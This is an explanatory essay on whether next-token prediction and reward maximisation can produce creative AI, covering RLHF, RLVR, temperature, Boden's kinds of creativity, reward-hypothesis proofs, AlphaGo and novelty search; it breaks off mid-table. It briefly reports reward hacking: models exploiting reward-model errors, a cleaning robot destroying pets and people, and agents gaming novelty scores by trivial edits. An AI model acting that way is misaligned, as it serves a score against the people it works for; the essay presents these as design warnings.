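# Can simple rewards and next-token prediction produce open-ended creativity in AI?

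## What do prediction, reward and creativity mean here?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for each piece of text that might come next. Developers train the models behind today's chat assistants and research agents in two broad phases. They first train the network to predict text, using trillions of words, and then to raise a reward, a single number that scores its answers. Neither the prediction target nor the reward contains a term for originality. People nevertheless use the resulting systems to write fiction, plan research and look for proofs, and researchers disagree about how much invention such training can produce. Some think that narrow targets limit it, while others think that a simple target, pursued in a rich enough setting, is all that general and creative behaviour requires.

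### Predicting the next token

Models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, tokens are nearly the same as words, but in other languages they tend to be smaller. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. For the token after "So long and thanks for", their example model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write, a program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

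Next-token prediction means training the network to give high probability to the token that actually came next. The measure of failure is the loss: minus the sum of the log-probabilities of each next token,

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token in position $t$. Take "The cat drank the milk", with each word as one token, and suppose the model gives the five words probabilities of 0.1, 0.02, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.4 in turn. Minus the natural logarithms of these are 2.30, 3.91, 3.00, 0.69 and 0.92, so the loss is 10.82. If training lifts the probability of "milk" to 0.8, the loss falls to 10.13. Had the text ended in "ink", to which the model gave one chance in a thousand, the loss would have been 16.81.

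The loss trains a model to match how often each ending occurs, not to predict only the most common one. Suppose the sentence ends in "milk" 40% of the time and in "cream" 60% of the time. The average loss on the last word is then lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives them probabilities of exactly 0.4 and 0.6. A model that put 0.99 on "cream" and the rest on "milk" would average 1.85.

Jurafsky and Martin stress how much a network can learn from predicting the next word. Learning some arithmetic helps it predict the word after "The square root of 4 is", and learning some literary history helps it predict the name after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". This phase produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts one with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George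 W. Bush, then drifts into the governor of Florida, executive orders and fragments of encyclopaedia text.

### Reward, and the usual order of training

The second target comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives rewards and adjusts. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation, or state. The reward is a single number, or scalar. In Lambert's simplest example, the program is a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature and 0 otherwise. The program starts by switching at random and gradually settles on heating the room when it is cold, because that policy collects more reward.

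Formally, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of rewards:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $r$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at step ten adds about 0.35 to the return.

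Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses a simpler setup, in which the prompt is the state, the whole answer is one action, and the model receives one reward at the end. Implementers usually set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1, so that every token counts equally.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this to tasks where nobody can write down what makes an answer good. Developers first train the base model on thousands of questions with good answers, still using the next-token loss, so that it learns to reply to questions. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers by those preferences. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that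 set the pattern, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model can learn to exploit its errors. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program that checks the answer replaces the reward model. Lambert gives the example of finding the sum of all primes below 20. The model can use any reasoning, and a short script extracts the final answer and gives 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the checker runs tests. Training then repeats a cycle: sample several answers to each question, adjust the parameters to make the correct answers more likely, and return to the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times.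 If the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, they provide no contrast to learn from, so many teams keep only problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80 per cent of the time. Many also drop the penalty for drift, since a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model. Dropping it leaves the policy freer to explore.

Developers usually train a base model first, then apply RLHF, then RLVR. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that Lambert helped develop, follows this order. DeepSeek's R1 instead went through its large RLVR stage before a final round that mixed checkable problems with preference scores. Reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for the next-token phase. Its share of training compute in leading models has grown since.

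### Temperature

Training sets the probability of each possible next token, and a separate rule determines which one is written. Always choosing the most likely token produces generic and repetitive text, according to *Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook. Choosing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities instead lets in odd ones, which are individually rare but so numerous that they appear often enough to spoil sentences.

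Temperature sampling lets the user move between these extremes. The network first computes a raw score $u_i$ for each token, and the program converts the scores into probabilities by

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. The chapter works this through for a toy vocabulary of four words, with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, as continuations of "So long and thanks for":

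| Next word | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

A higher temperature makes the probabilities of the possible next words more even but never changes their ranking. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) found that temperature correlated weakly with novelty and moderately with incoherence in story-writing. These results mostly contradict the common description of temperature as a model's creativity setting.

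### Three kinds of creativity

Under psychologists' standard definition, a product is creative if it is both new and valuable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). The philosopher Margaret Boden adds that it must be surprising. Her *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004) distinguishes three kinds of creativity, each with its own kind of surprise.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a mermaid joins a woman and a fish. Computers and people can easily put two things side by side, but the combination needs to have a point. Cartoonists who drew Ken Livingstone, then mayor of London, as a newt relied on readers knowing that he was fond of newts.

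Exploratory creativity means searching within the rules of an existing style, which Boden calls a conceptual space. For example, a street artist might find a better way to capture the hint of a smile without changing their sketching style, because the style already allowed it.

Transformative creativity changes the rules of a style, making possible ideas that the old rules excluded. A poet who gave up the limerick's rhymes for blank verse would do this on a small scale, and Schoenberg did it on a large scale when he dropped the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in the same key.

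Whether an idea explores a space or transforms it depends on how one defines the space. Atonal music breaks the rules of tonal music, but it is also a region in the space of all arrangements of sound. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a discovery and still disagree about whether it was transformative. Boden advises asking how creative an idea is, and in which ways, instead of whether it is creative.

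Boden also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to knitting up a ravelled sleeve has had a creative idea, although Shakespeare had it first. Boden adds that the girl deserves less credit if someone had been feeding her the ingredients in conversation. Both points apply to language models. An idea is new to a model if neither its training text nor the prompt contained it, and new to the world if nobody had had it before. Since the training text may cover most of the internet, it is hard to establish even that an idea is new to the model.

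Some researchers set a more demanding standard, open-endedness. A system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from.

### Within and beyond the training distribution

In machine learning, a model generalises when it does well on cases that were absent from its training data. It generalises within the training distribution when the new cases come from the same source as the training data. For example, a model trained on adding three-digit numbers might correctly add a pair it hasn't seen. It generalises beyond the distribution when the new cases come from a different source, such as problems that involve adding ten-digit numbers.

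A model can produce many new outputs that still fit the distribution of its training data. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built small artificial tasks in which a model must generate strings that follow the same hidden pattern as its training examples without copying any of them. They chose these tasks because they make originality measurable, and they acknowledge that the tasks are much simpler than real invention.

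Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, distinguish interpolation between known examples, extrapolation beyond them, and "hyperpolation", which alters or drops one of the dimensions that define the domain. They hold that agents built on language models can do the first two, and so achieve combinational and exploratory creativity but not transformative creativity. They classify even a new formula that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 derived in theoretical physics as extrapolation, because the model found a pattern in simpler cases and extended it. They admit that nobody knows how to test systematically for transformative creativity and that the problem may have no solution, which makes their negative verdict hard to check.

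### Four places where a limit could arise

Sceptics claim that a model trained to imitate text and then to raise a score will recombine and explore what people have already written, but seldom go beyond it. They conclude that developers need richer training objectives, such as predicting several tokens at once or rewarding novelty itself.

Optimists claim that predicting human text well, or solving a wide enough range of checkable problems, requires general skill, and that the ability to invent comes with that skill. They can cite Lambert's observation that gains from RLVR carry over to new questions and to some domains outside the training set.

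Much of the argument turns on where a limit is supposed to lie, and there are four candidates.

Predicting one token at a time doesn't rule out any text, because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Defining a suitable reward is harder. Boden noted in 2004 that it was relatively easy to write programs that altered their own rules and produced startling images. It was hard to state aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to choose among the results, so a person had to choose. Where the criteria were clear, as in locating leaks in oil pipelines, the program could make the selection itself. RLVR works in domains with such clear criteria, while RLHF is an attempt to learn values that are hard to state by using examples.

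Suppose the objective is right and the optimiser is perfect. A predictor would then produce each continuation, including rare ones, as often as it occurs in its source. Whether that includes ideas nobody has written down yet depends on whether the source is the finite set of existing texts or the human thinking that produced them and could produce more. A reward maximiser, however, need not produce any variety. If two proofs both score 1, a policy that always gives the first earns as much reward as one that alternates between them.

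Real training uses finite data and small updates, and it may end far from the optimum. On their artificial tasks, Nagarajan and colleagues found that models trained on next tokens memorised more and invented less than models trained to predict several tokens together. They describe this as inefficient use of data and don't claim that next-token training makes invention impossible. RLVR has a similar weakness, because if the model never solves a problem, there is no correct answer to reinforce.

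*How outputs are sampled.* A model may give some probability to an original answer that the sampling rule almost never draws. One way to look for such answers is to measure pass@k, which is how often at least one of k samples is correct. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that language models cannot go beyond existing thought because they sample from a model of human language. But the temperature formula gives every token a probability above zero, so any text is possible unless a further rule cuts off rare tokens. Their argument can therefore only be about how improbable original texts are, which has to be tested by experiment.

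## Is maximising a single reward number enough in principle?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. This idea, called the reward hypothesis, concerns only what a reward can express. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, made a bolder proposal in *Reward is enough*. They suggested that maximising a simple reward in a complex world is enough for an agent, meaning any system that observes and acts, to develop perception, language and the other abilities associated with intelligence.

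If the reward hypothesis is false, some creative goals may be impossible to express as a reward. If the bolder proposal is false, developers could express a goal correctly and still not get the inventiveness they hoped for.

### Which goals fit into one number

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, 2022) worked out which goals the hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is the sequence of everything an agent has observed and done. Since chance affects what happens, the ranking must also cover gambles, such as a 30% chance of one history and a 70% chance of another. They prove that a standard reward can reproduce such a ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions. They also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it.

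Four of the conditions go back to the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern on rational choice in the 1940s.

Completeness requires that, of any two gambles, either one is better or both are equally good, so no pair can be incomparable. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) doubt in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that people's values always meet this requirement. They give the example of happiness and justice, which many philosophers think are incomparable. A single reward number ranks any two options or makes them equal, even where the person can't compare them.

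Transitivity means that someone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. Numbers can't represent a circular ranking that puts C above A, because C's number would have to be both smaller and larger than A's.

Independence means that mixing the same alternative into both sides of a comparison doesn't change the result. A person who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate. Bowling and colleagues show that goals that put a limit on an average can break this rule. Suppose a company wants the highest average profit among plans with an average safety score of at least zero. Plan A has a profit of 1 and a safety score of 0, while plan B has a profit of 5 and a safety score of −1, so the company must choose A. Now mix each plan, half and half, with plan C, which has no profit and a safety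 score of 1. The mix with A has an average profit of 0.5. The mix with B has an average profit of 2.5 and an acceptable safety score of 0, so the company switches to B. No reward can reproduce this switch, because C adds the same amount to the expected total of both mixes.

Independence also explains why a reward maximiser need not vary its answers. It implies that a random mix of two equally ranked proofs ranks no higher than either one alone. Someone who wants half the answers to use one proof and half the other therefore can't express that by scoring answers separately, and would have to score a whole batch.

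Continuity rules out absolute priorities. If A is better than B and B is better than C, there must be some odds at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose a laboratory would give up any number of discoveries to avoid even a small chance of an accident, but otherwise wants as many discoveries as possible. Let A be a safe year with many discoveries, B a safe year with few, and C a year with an accident. Any chance of C, however small, makes the gamble worse than B, and removing that chance makes it better than B. No odds make the two equally good, so no finite penalty for accidents can reproduce the laboratory's preferences.

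These four conditions already guarantee a reward of a sort. There is then a function $u$ that gives each history a value, and the reward for the latest step $t$ after a history $h$ can simply be the improvement that the step made:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

The trouble is that this reward may depend on everything that has ever happened, and a real agent or supervisor may not have the memory to compute it. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the present state and action. For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. It requires the value of a step $t$ followed by a future $h$ to have the form

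$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on $t$. An early step may make everything after it count for less, but it may never reverse which of two futures is better. The condition fails when what is worth doing next depends on what the agent has already done.

### A task that no immediate reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a very small example of such a failure. One can picture its two abstract states and two actions as two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. The agent passes through both rooms whatever it does, and its task is to press a different colour in each, either red then blue or blue then red.

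Suppose the reward can depend only on the room and the button. If red in the left room and blue in the right room each earn 1, red-then-blue earns 2 but blue-then-red earns nothing. To make blue-then-red earn 2 as well, the designer has to reward the other two presses. If those also earn 1 each, every combination earns 2, including red-then-red and blue-then-blue, which break the rule.

No cleverer choice of payments helps. Write $L_r$ and $L_b$ for the contributions of red and blue in the left room to the total, and $R_r$ and $R_b$ for those in the right. If both correct policies earn the highest possible total $M$, then

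$$(L_r + R_b) + (L_b + R_r) = 2M = (L_r + R_r) + (L_b + R_b).$$

The right-hand side is the sum of what the two wrong policies earn. Neither can earn more than $M$, so both must earn exactly $M$.

The same thing happens on a grid where the agent must always move in one direction but may choose which. A reward based on position and movement can't make those four policies better than all the others. Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly all settings some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They warn that this trend may depend on the environments they picked, but it suggests that creative goals may be hard to express as a reward, since they usually accept many dissimilar answers.

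They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to write the reward in advance.

The two-room problem is easy to fix, though, by adding a memory to the state. If the state includes the colour that the agent pressed in the left room, the reward can be 1 for pressing the other colour in the right room, which is still a single number.

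### Rewarding what nobody has made before

"Make something that nobody has made before" is a goal of this kind. Suppose an agent can make X, worth 3, or Y, worth 2, and repeats are worth nothing. X is the better choice at first, but Y is better once the agent has made X. By the formula for temporal γ-indifference, the value of X followed by X is $r(X) + \gamma(X)u(X)$, and the value of X followed by Y is $r(X) + \gamma(X)u(Y)$. Since $u(X)$ is larger than $u(Y)$ and $\gamma(X)$ is not negative, repeating X is always worth at least as much as switching to Y. A reward that depends only on the object therefore can't express the goal.

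A single reward can favour novelty if it also depends on an archive of earlier work. If $u$ is the total value of the distinct things made so far, the improvement formula gives a reward of 3 for the first X and 0 for every later one. Rewarding novelty therefore requires a record of what exists, but not several rewards or a different kind of mathematics.

Keeping such a record is harder than the example suggests. With ten possible actions at each step, there are $10^{20}$ sequences of twenty actions, and Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards that depend on arbitrary histories are reasonable to learn from. A summary of the past, such as a searchable database, is more practical, but then someone has to decide what counts as a repeat. If any difference counts as new, an agent can collect the reward by changing a comma. The reward must also measure worth, the part Boden found hard to state.

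Who can see the archive also matters. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to cases where the designer observes more than the agent and computes the reward from those observations. A developer could thus check each output against every published paper and send the agent only a score. But an agent without access to the archive would see the same output earn 1 on one day and 0 on the next, and could not predict which.

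In the usual form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), neither the model nor the checker has an archive of earlier answers, so a thousand copies of the same correct proof each earn a reward of 1. A developer who wants new proofs would have to give the checker the earlier ones for comparison.

### What a maximiser would learn to do

Silver and colleagues hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward, so a designer would not need to specify each ability separately or write down a creative goal.

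"Reward Is Enough" uses as its main example a kitchen robot whose only reward measures cleanliness, for instance as judged by a person who checks the kitchen from time to time. To keep it clean, the robot has to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, handle them, and remember where they are. It does better if it can also follow a conversation well enough to predict the next mess, or persuade small children to make less mess. The paper argues that the robot would develop perception, motor control, memory, language and social skill by maximising this single reward. It makes a similar case for animals, using the example of a squirrel rewarded for reducing its hunger.

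"Reward is enough" argues that the choice of reward hardly matters as long as the world is rich enough. An agent that receives 1 for each round pebble might learn about tides, recruit people to help, quarry stone and shape new pebbles from it, invent machinery, and found a company. The paper says little else about invention. It lists imagination and creativity among the abilities that readers might consider for themselves, but doesn't analyse either. The agent would also invent only as a means of getting pebbles, with no reason to try a new machine unless it expected more of them in the end.

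The argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that if earning a high reward requires an ability, any agent that earns it must have that ability. This is close to true by definition, and it describes a perfect or near-perfect maximiser. The second, which Silver and colleagues offer as a conjecture, is that learning by trial and error will produce such agents in practice. They don't guarantee how much experience this would take, and they acknowledge that one can construct environments in which learning fails. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) criticises them for supporting the thesis with repeated assertion instead of specific evidence. The criticism is fair for language and social intelligence, where they mostly describe how reward could lead to the ability, but they had results in board games.

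### Move 37 and AlphaZero

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a move professionals would hardly have considered in that position. AlphaGo's model of human play put the probability of a human making the move at about 1 in 10,000. Some commentators at first took it for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

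AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then played against itself to learn which positions lead to wins. Imitation alone would have had a one in 10,000 chance of producing move 37. AlphaGo played it because it also searched through possible moves, guided by estimates of who would win.

AlphaZero learned without any human games. It played against itself, with a reward of 0 until the end of the game and then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had split Go into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective, and had trouble combining them. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero found new opening sequences, used surprising shapes, and learned to play safe when ahead, although its reward included no term for any of these. The same method produced a different set of skills in chess.

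These discoveries in Go refute the simplest sceptical claim, that a program maximising a single number can't discover anything its designers or teachers didn't already know. In Boden's terms the discoveries were exploratory, because the rules of Go stayed the same. But a player who had thought of accepted opening theory as the rules of good style might call the discoveries transformative.

Go was also an unusually easy place to look for discoveries. Its rules are exact, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Each game takes little computation, so a program can play millions of them. Every game has a clear result, and in self-play the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, which keeps the problem at a useful level of difficulty. By contrast, biologists have no perfect simulator of a cell, and novelists get no final score. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and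 Sutton (2025) acknowledged that agents of this type did not progress from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones with many ill-defined rewards.

### Several goals behind one number

Outside games, people usually want several things at once. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that maximising reward may be enough for learning and imitation, but deny that a single number can adequately represent conflicting goals. They would give the agent a separate reward for each objective and let it weigh them explicitly.

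Part of their argument is about weighted sums, the usual way of combining objectives. Suppose three research ideas have novelty and soundness scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Many people would choose the third because it is the only one with some novelty and some soundness, but no weighted sum ranks it first. If novelty has weight $w$ and soundness has weight $1-w$, the first two ideas score $10w$ and $10(1-w)$. At least one of these is always 5 or more, while the third idea always scores 4.

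This objection shows that a weighted sum is a bad way to build the single number, but there are other ways. Multiplying the two scores gives 0, 0 and 16, so the balanced idea wins. If the scores build up over many steps, the agent needs the running totals in its state, which is the same fix as for the two rooms.

Strict priorities are a more serious case. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can represent a goal such as "safety first, and output only to break ties". For gambles, this follows because such a goal violates the continuity condition. Bowling and colleagues agree that lists of rewards can express more goals than single numbers can, but add that any goal only a list can express breaks at least one of the five conditions. One can take that as a fault in the goals. Some risk of an accident always remains, so a laboratory that refused to trade any such risk for any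 number of discoveries could never operate. Also, if there are finitely many policies to choose from, a large enough penalty for accidents leads to the same choice as a strict priority.

Vamplew and colleagues also raise a problem that doesn't depend on what a single number can express. An agent that sees only a combined reward has no record of what earned it. If users stop caring about novelty and want only soundness, an agent with separate scores for the two can switch at once, while one that saw only their product must learn again from scratch. Separate scores would also let the agent explain why it preferred one idea to another. Silver and colleagues would answer that an agent can learn from everything it observes, not just its reward. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent might develop its own internal rewards, but reply that building in the objectives is easier when designers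 already know them. That seems right, but it is a practical reason to use separate rewards and doesn't show that a single number can't be enough in principle.

### Rewards that pull in opposite directions

In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks the reader to design the brain of a young songbird that must learn to sing. To improve, the bird needs more reward for better singing. But it also has to divide its time between practising and looking for food, and the worse it sings, the more it needs to practise. For that decision, practice should be more rewarding when the bird sings badly.

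Sending two reward signals to two parts of the brain solves this problem. The part that controls the song receives more reward for better singing, and the part that plans the day receives more reward for practising when the singing is bad. According to Byrnes, neuroscientists have found this arrangement in real birds. If the reward instead followed the rate of improvement, a bad singer that improves slowly would lose interest just when it ought to keep practising. Rewarding the thought "I want to sing well" would work, but a bird probably can't have that thought, and nobody knows how to wire a brain to recognise it.

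Byrnes's other main example is a man called Ned, whose whole brain learns from a single signal to make bad events less likely. While camping, Ned hears a scuttling noise, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. His brain then makes camping less attractive, but it also makes him less likely to open his eyes at the next scuttling noise or to recognise a spider when he sees one, because either failure would have spared him the shock. Byrnes concludes that perception has to learn from something else, such as predicting what comes next. The same problem applies to discovery, since a research agent that learned as Ned does might come to misread its failed experiments.

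Byrnes anticipates the reply that a system with several learning signals is still a reinforcement learner, only a more sophisticated one. Silver and colleagues allow for such a system. They say that an effective agent may learn to predict its observations, and that its internal reward may differ from the designer's goal as long as it serves that goal. On this reading, one number defines success, but parts of the agent may learn from any signal that helps achieve it. Byrnes's objection then rules out training every part of an agent on the same reward, but does not refute the reward hypothesis.

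Language models already depart from that plan, because they acquire most of their knowledge through next-token prediction before any training on reward. The separation between knowledge and reward is incomplete, since RLHF and RLVR usually adjust the same parameters that hold the knowledge.

### Optimisation and invention

Glukhov (2022), who works in AI research at the bank JPMorgan Chase, returns to the kitchen robot example in *Reward is not enough*. A robot that maximises cleanliness might destroy every source of mess, including utensils, pets, children and their parents. To prevent this, a person has to supply constraints and revise them whenever the family gets a new pet or has a child. Glukhov infers that much of the intelligence in a useful robot comes from outside the reward.

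This objection doesn't refute the claim about abilities. A robot that could outwit a household to eliminate mess would be very capable, and Silver and colleagues never claimed that rewarding cleanliness would make it kind. But the objection is a sound warning about design, and Vamplew and colleagues make the same point about the pebble collector. The warning also applies to creative goals, because a more inventive agent will find more ways to satisfy a careless definition of novelty.

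Glukhov's deeper argument is that no agent trained on a single reward could get from optimisation to invention. The example is sending a message over a noisy line. A crude remedy is to repeat the message. Each repetition makes an error less likely but lengthens the transmission by the same amount, so there is a best number of repetitions, which an agent could find by trial and error. Engineers found a much better method, block codes, which add a few check digits computed from the whole block. To protect four binary digits against a single error, triple repetition sends twelve digits, while a code that Richard Hamming published in 1950 sends seven. Glukhov calls choosing the number of repetitions an optimisation and the block code an invention.

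The conclusion depends on what the agent can do. If it can only set the number of repetitions, it will never produce a block code, but neither would a person limited to that action. If its actions include writing programs that encode and decode messages, it can write a block code, and a reward for efficient and reliable transmission ranks block codes above repetition. A perfect maximiser would therefore use one. A real agent might not find one, because random changes to a program for repeating messages will almost never produce a working block code.

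Glukhov also observes that the typical innovator can expect a negligible or even slightly negative reward, since society captures most of the gains. An agent that maximises expected reward might then never innovate, but this depends heavily on how long it can keep collecting rewards. Suppose an agent has a familiar method that earns 1 per use and 1,000 untried methods. One of the untried methods earns 100 per use and the rest earn nothing, but the agent doesn't know which one it is. For a single turn, the familiar method is better, because a random untried one earns 0.1 on average. With 10,000 turns ahead, the agent should search, provided that it remembers what it finds. It will need about 500 tries on average and can then earn 100 per turn for the remaining 9,500.

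Glukhov also makes an objection about literature. Nobody can name the reward that turned false cries of "wolf" into storytelling, and if one invents a special reward for each art after the fact, the theory explains nothing. This is a good reason to doubt "Reward is enough" as an account of human culture, but a weaker reason to doubt that an artificial agent could write something original, because the agent's designer chooses its reward and so knows what it is.

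### Human text as the limit

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton keep the single reward but shift the argument to the limits of training data. They argue that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities, but that new theorems and technologies lie outside existing human knowledge and so can't be in the training text. *Reward is enough* had already made this point, noting that recordings of squirrels gathering nuts are unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester.

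Silver and Sutton also criticise rewards that come from human opinion. When an expert judges an agent's proposal without seeing its consequences, the agent can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. A panel of professionals scoring moves one at a time might have marked down AlphaGo's Move 37, whereas a reward based on the game's result would count in its favour. Silver and Sutton therefore want grounded rewards, which measure what happens after the agent acts. A tutor would be rewarded according to a student's exam results, and an agent that designs materials according to measurements of their strength. A person can also provide a grounded reward, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good instead of judging the recipe.

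For a system that serves many users, they suggest a neural network that combines such signals into one number according to the user's goal. If someone asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and step counts, and gradually correct the weight it gives each one based on the user's satisfaction. This partly answers Vamplew and colleagues' objection, since the weights can change. It helps less with art. A story's consequences are its effects on readers, so a reader's verdict is already about as grounded as a reward for fiction can be, though it is limited by the reader's taste.

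Silver and Sutton also want agents to operate in long streams of experience, where an action may bring reward months later. Most language models have worked in short episodes and carried little from one to the next. Long streams could matter for invention because, as in the example of the 1,000 untried methods, searching is worthwhile only if the agent can later use what it finds.

Their best example, however, combines experience with human data. AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated roughly 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. RLVR also starts from human data, since its base model is trained on human text. AlphaProof is therefore good evidence that imitation alone is limiting, but it doesn't show that an agent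 is better off without human text.

Both men now have companies that pursue the idea. Silver leads Ineffable Intelligence, a London firm. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes it as "anti-LLM" and as a builder of reinforcement learning "superlearners". By September it was valued at $5 billion and had added six "cofounders", several of them from Google DeepMind, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). The valuation shows that investors take the idea seriously. The firm aims to reach superintelligence with the methods that DeepMind used for games, but it still has to find substitutes for the exact rules and clear winners that made those methods work.

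Sutton has founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, and both founders call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their reason is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every model of it is a rough approximation, and the agent has to keep correcting its model from its own experience. If they are right, any fixed collection of text or fixed simulator would be too small, however good it was.

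Sutton had made a related claim in a June 2025 lecture in Singapore. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he said that language models still couldn't generate new knowledge through experience, which he defined as data from interacting with the world. By that definition, a language model that tries thousands of proofs and learns from the checker's results is already gaining experience, though of a very narrow world. But unlike the agents that Sutton and Javed want to build, it can't go on learning once its training has ended.

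## Does a fixed objective get in the way of discovery?

A reward can correctly specify a goal and still be a poor guide to reaching it. Developers often reward progress towards a distant goal. In a maze, for example, a robot might score higher the closer it stops to the exit. This works if the route keeps getting closer to the exit. But if the only route first leads away from the exit, robots that get only partway along it score badly, and training discards them in favour of robots stuck in a dead end near the exit.

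Researchers call an objective deceptive when it leads a search astray like this. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compare deception to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around the fingers when one pulls. To escape, one has to push the fingers together first, which seems like the wrong direction. They argue that deception gets worse as goals become more ambitious, because people know fewer of the steps in advance and can't reward steps they don't know about.

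A perfect optimiser would still solve the maze, since stopping at the exit earns the highest score. Deception therefore limits what training finds in practice, and how much it matters depends on the search method.

### Novelty search

To avoid this problem, Lehman and Stanley stopped rewarding progress towards the objective. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, scores each one, and copies the high scorers with small random changes. In their version, called novelty search, the score measures only how much a candidate's behaviour differs from earlier behaviour.

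The experimenter first chooses a behaviour descriptor, a list of numbers that sums up what a candidate did. For the maze, Lehman and Stanley used the two coordinates of the place where the robot stopped. The program runs each candidate and compares its descriptor with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual in their time. The novelty of candidate $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_k$:

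$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

In the maze, the distance between two robots is the square of the gap between their stopping places. With $k = 3$, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores 4.7, while one that stops 10, 11 and 12 units away scores 121.7 and is more likely to have offspring. A robot whose score passes a threshold also enters the archive, so later robots gain little by stopping in the same place. A separate test ends the search when a robot reaches the exit, but it doesn't affect the scores.

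The robots had six sensors for nearby walls and a rough compass pointing to the exit, and a small neural network steered each one. Lehman and Stanley ran the same algorithm 40 times on each of two mazes with each of three scores, and counted the runs that produced a robot able to reach the exit:

| Score | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
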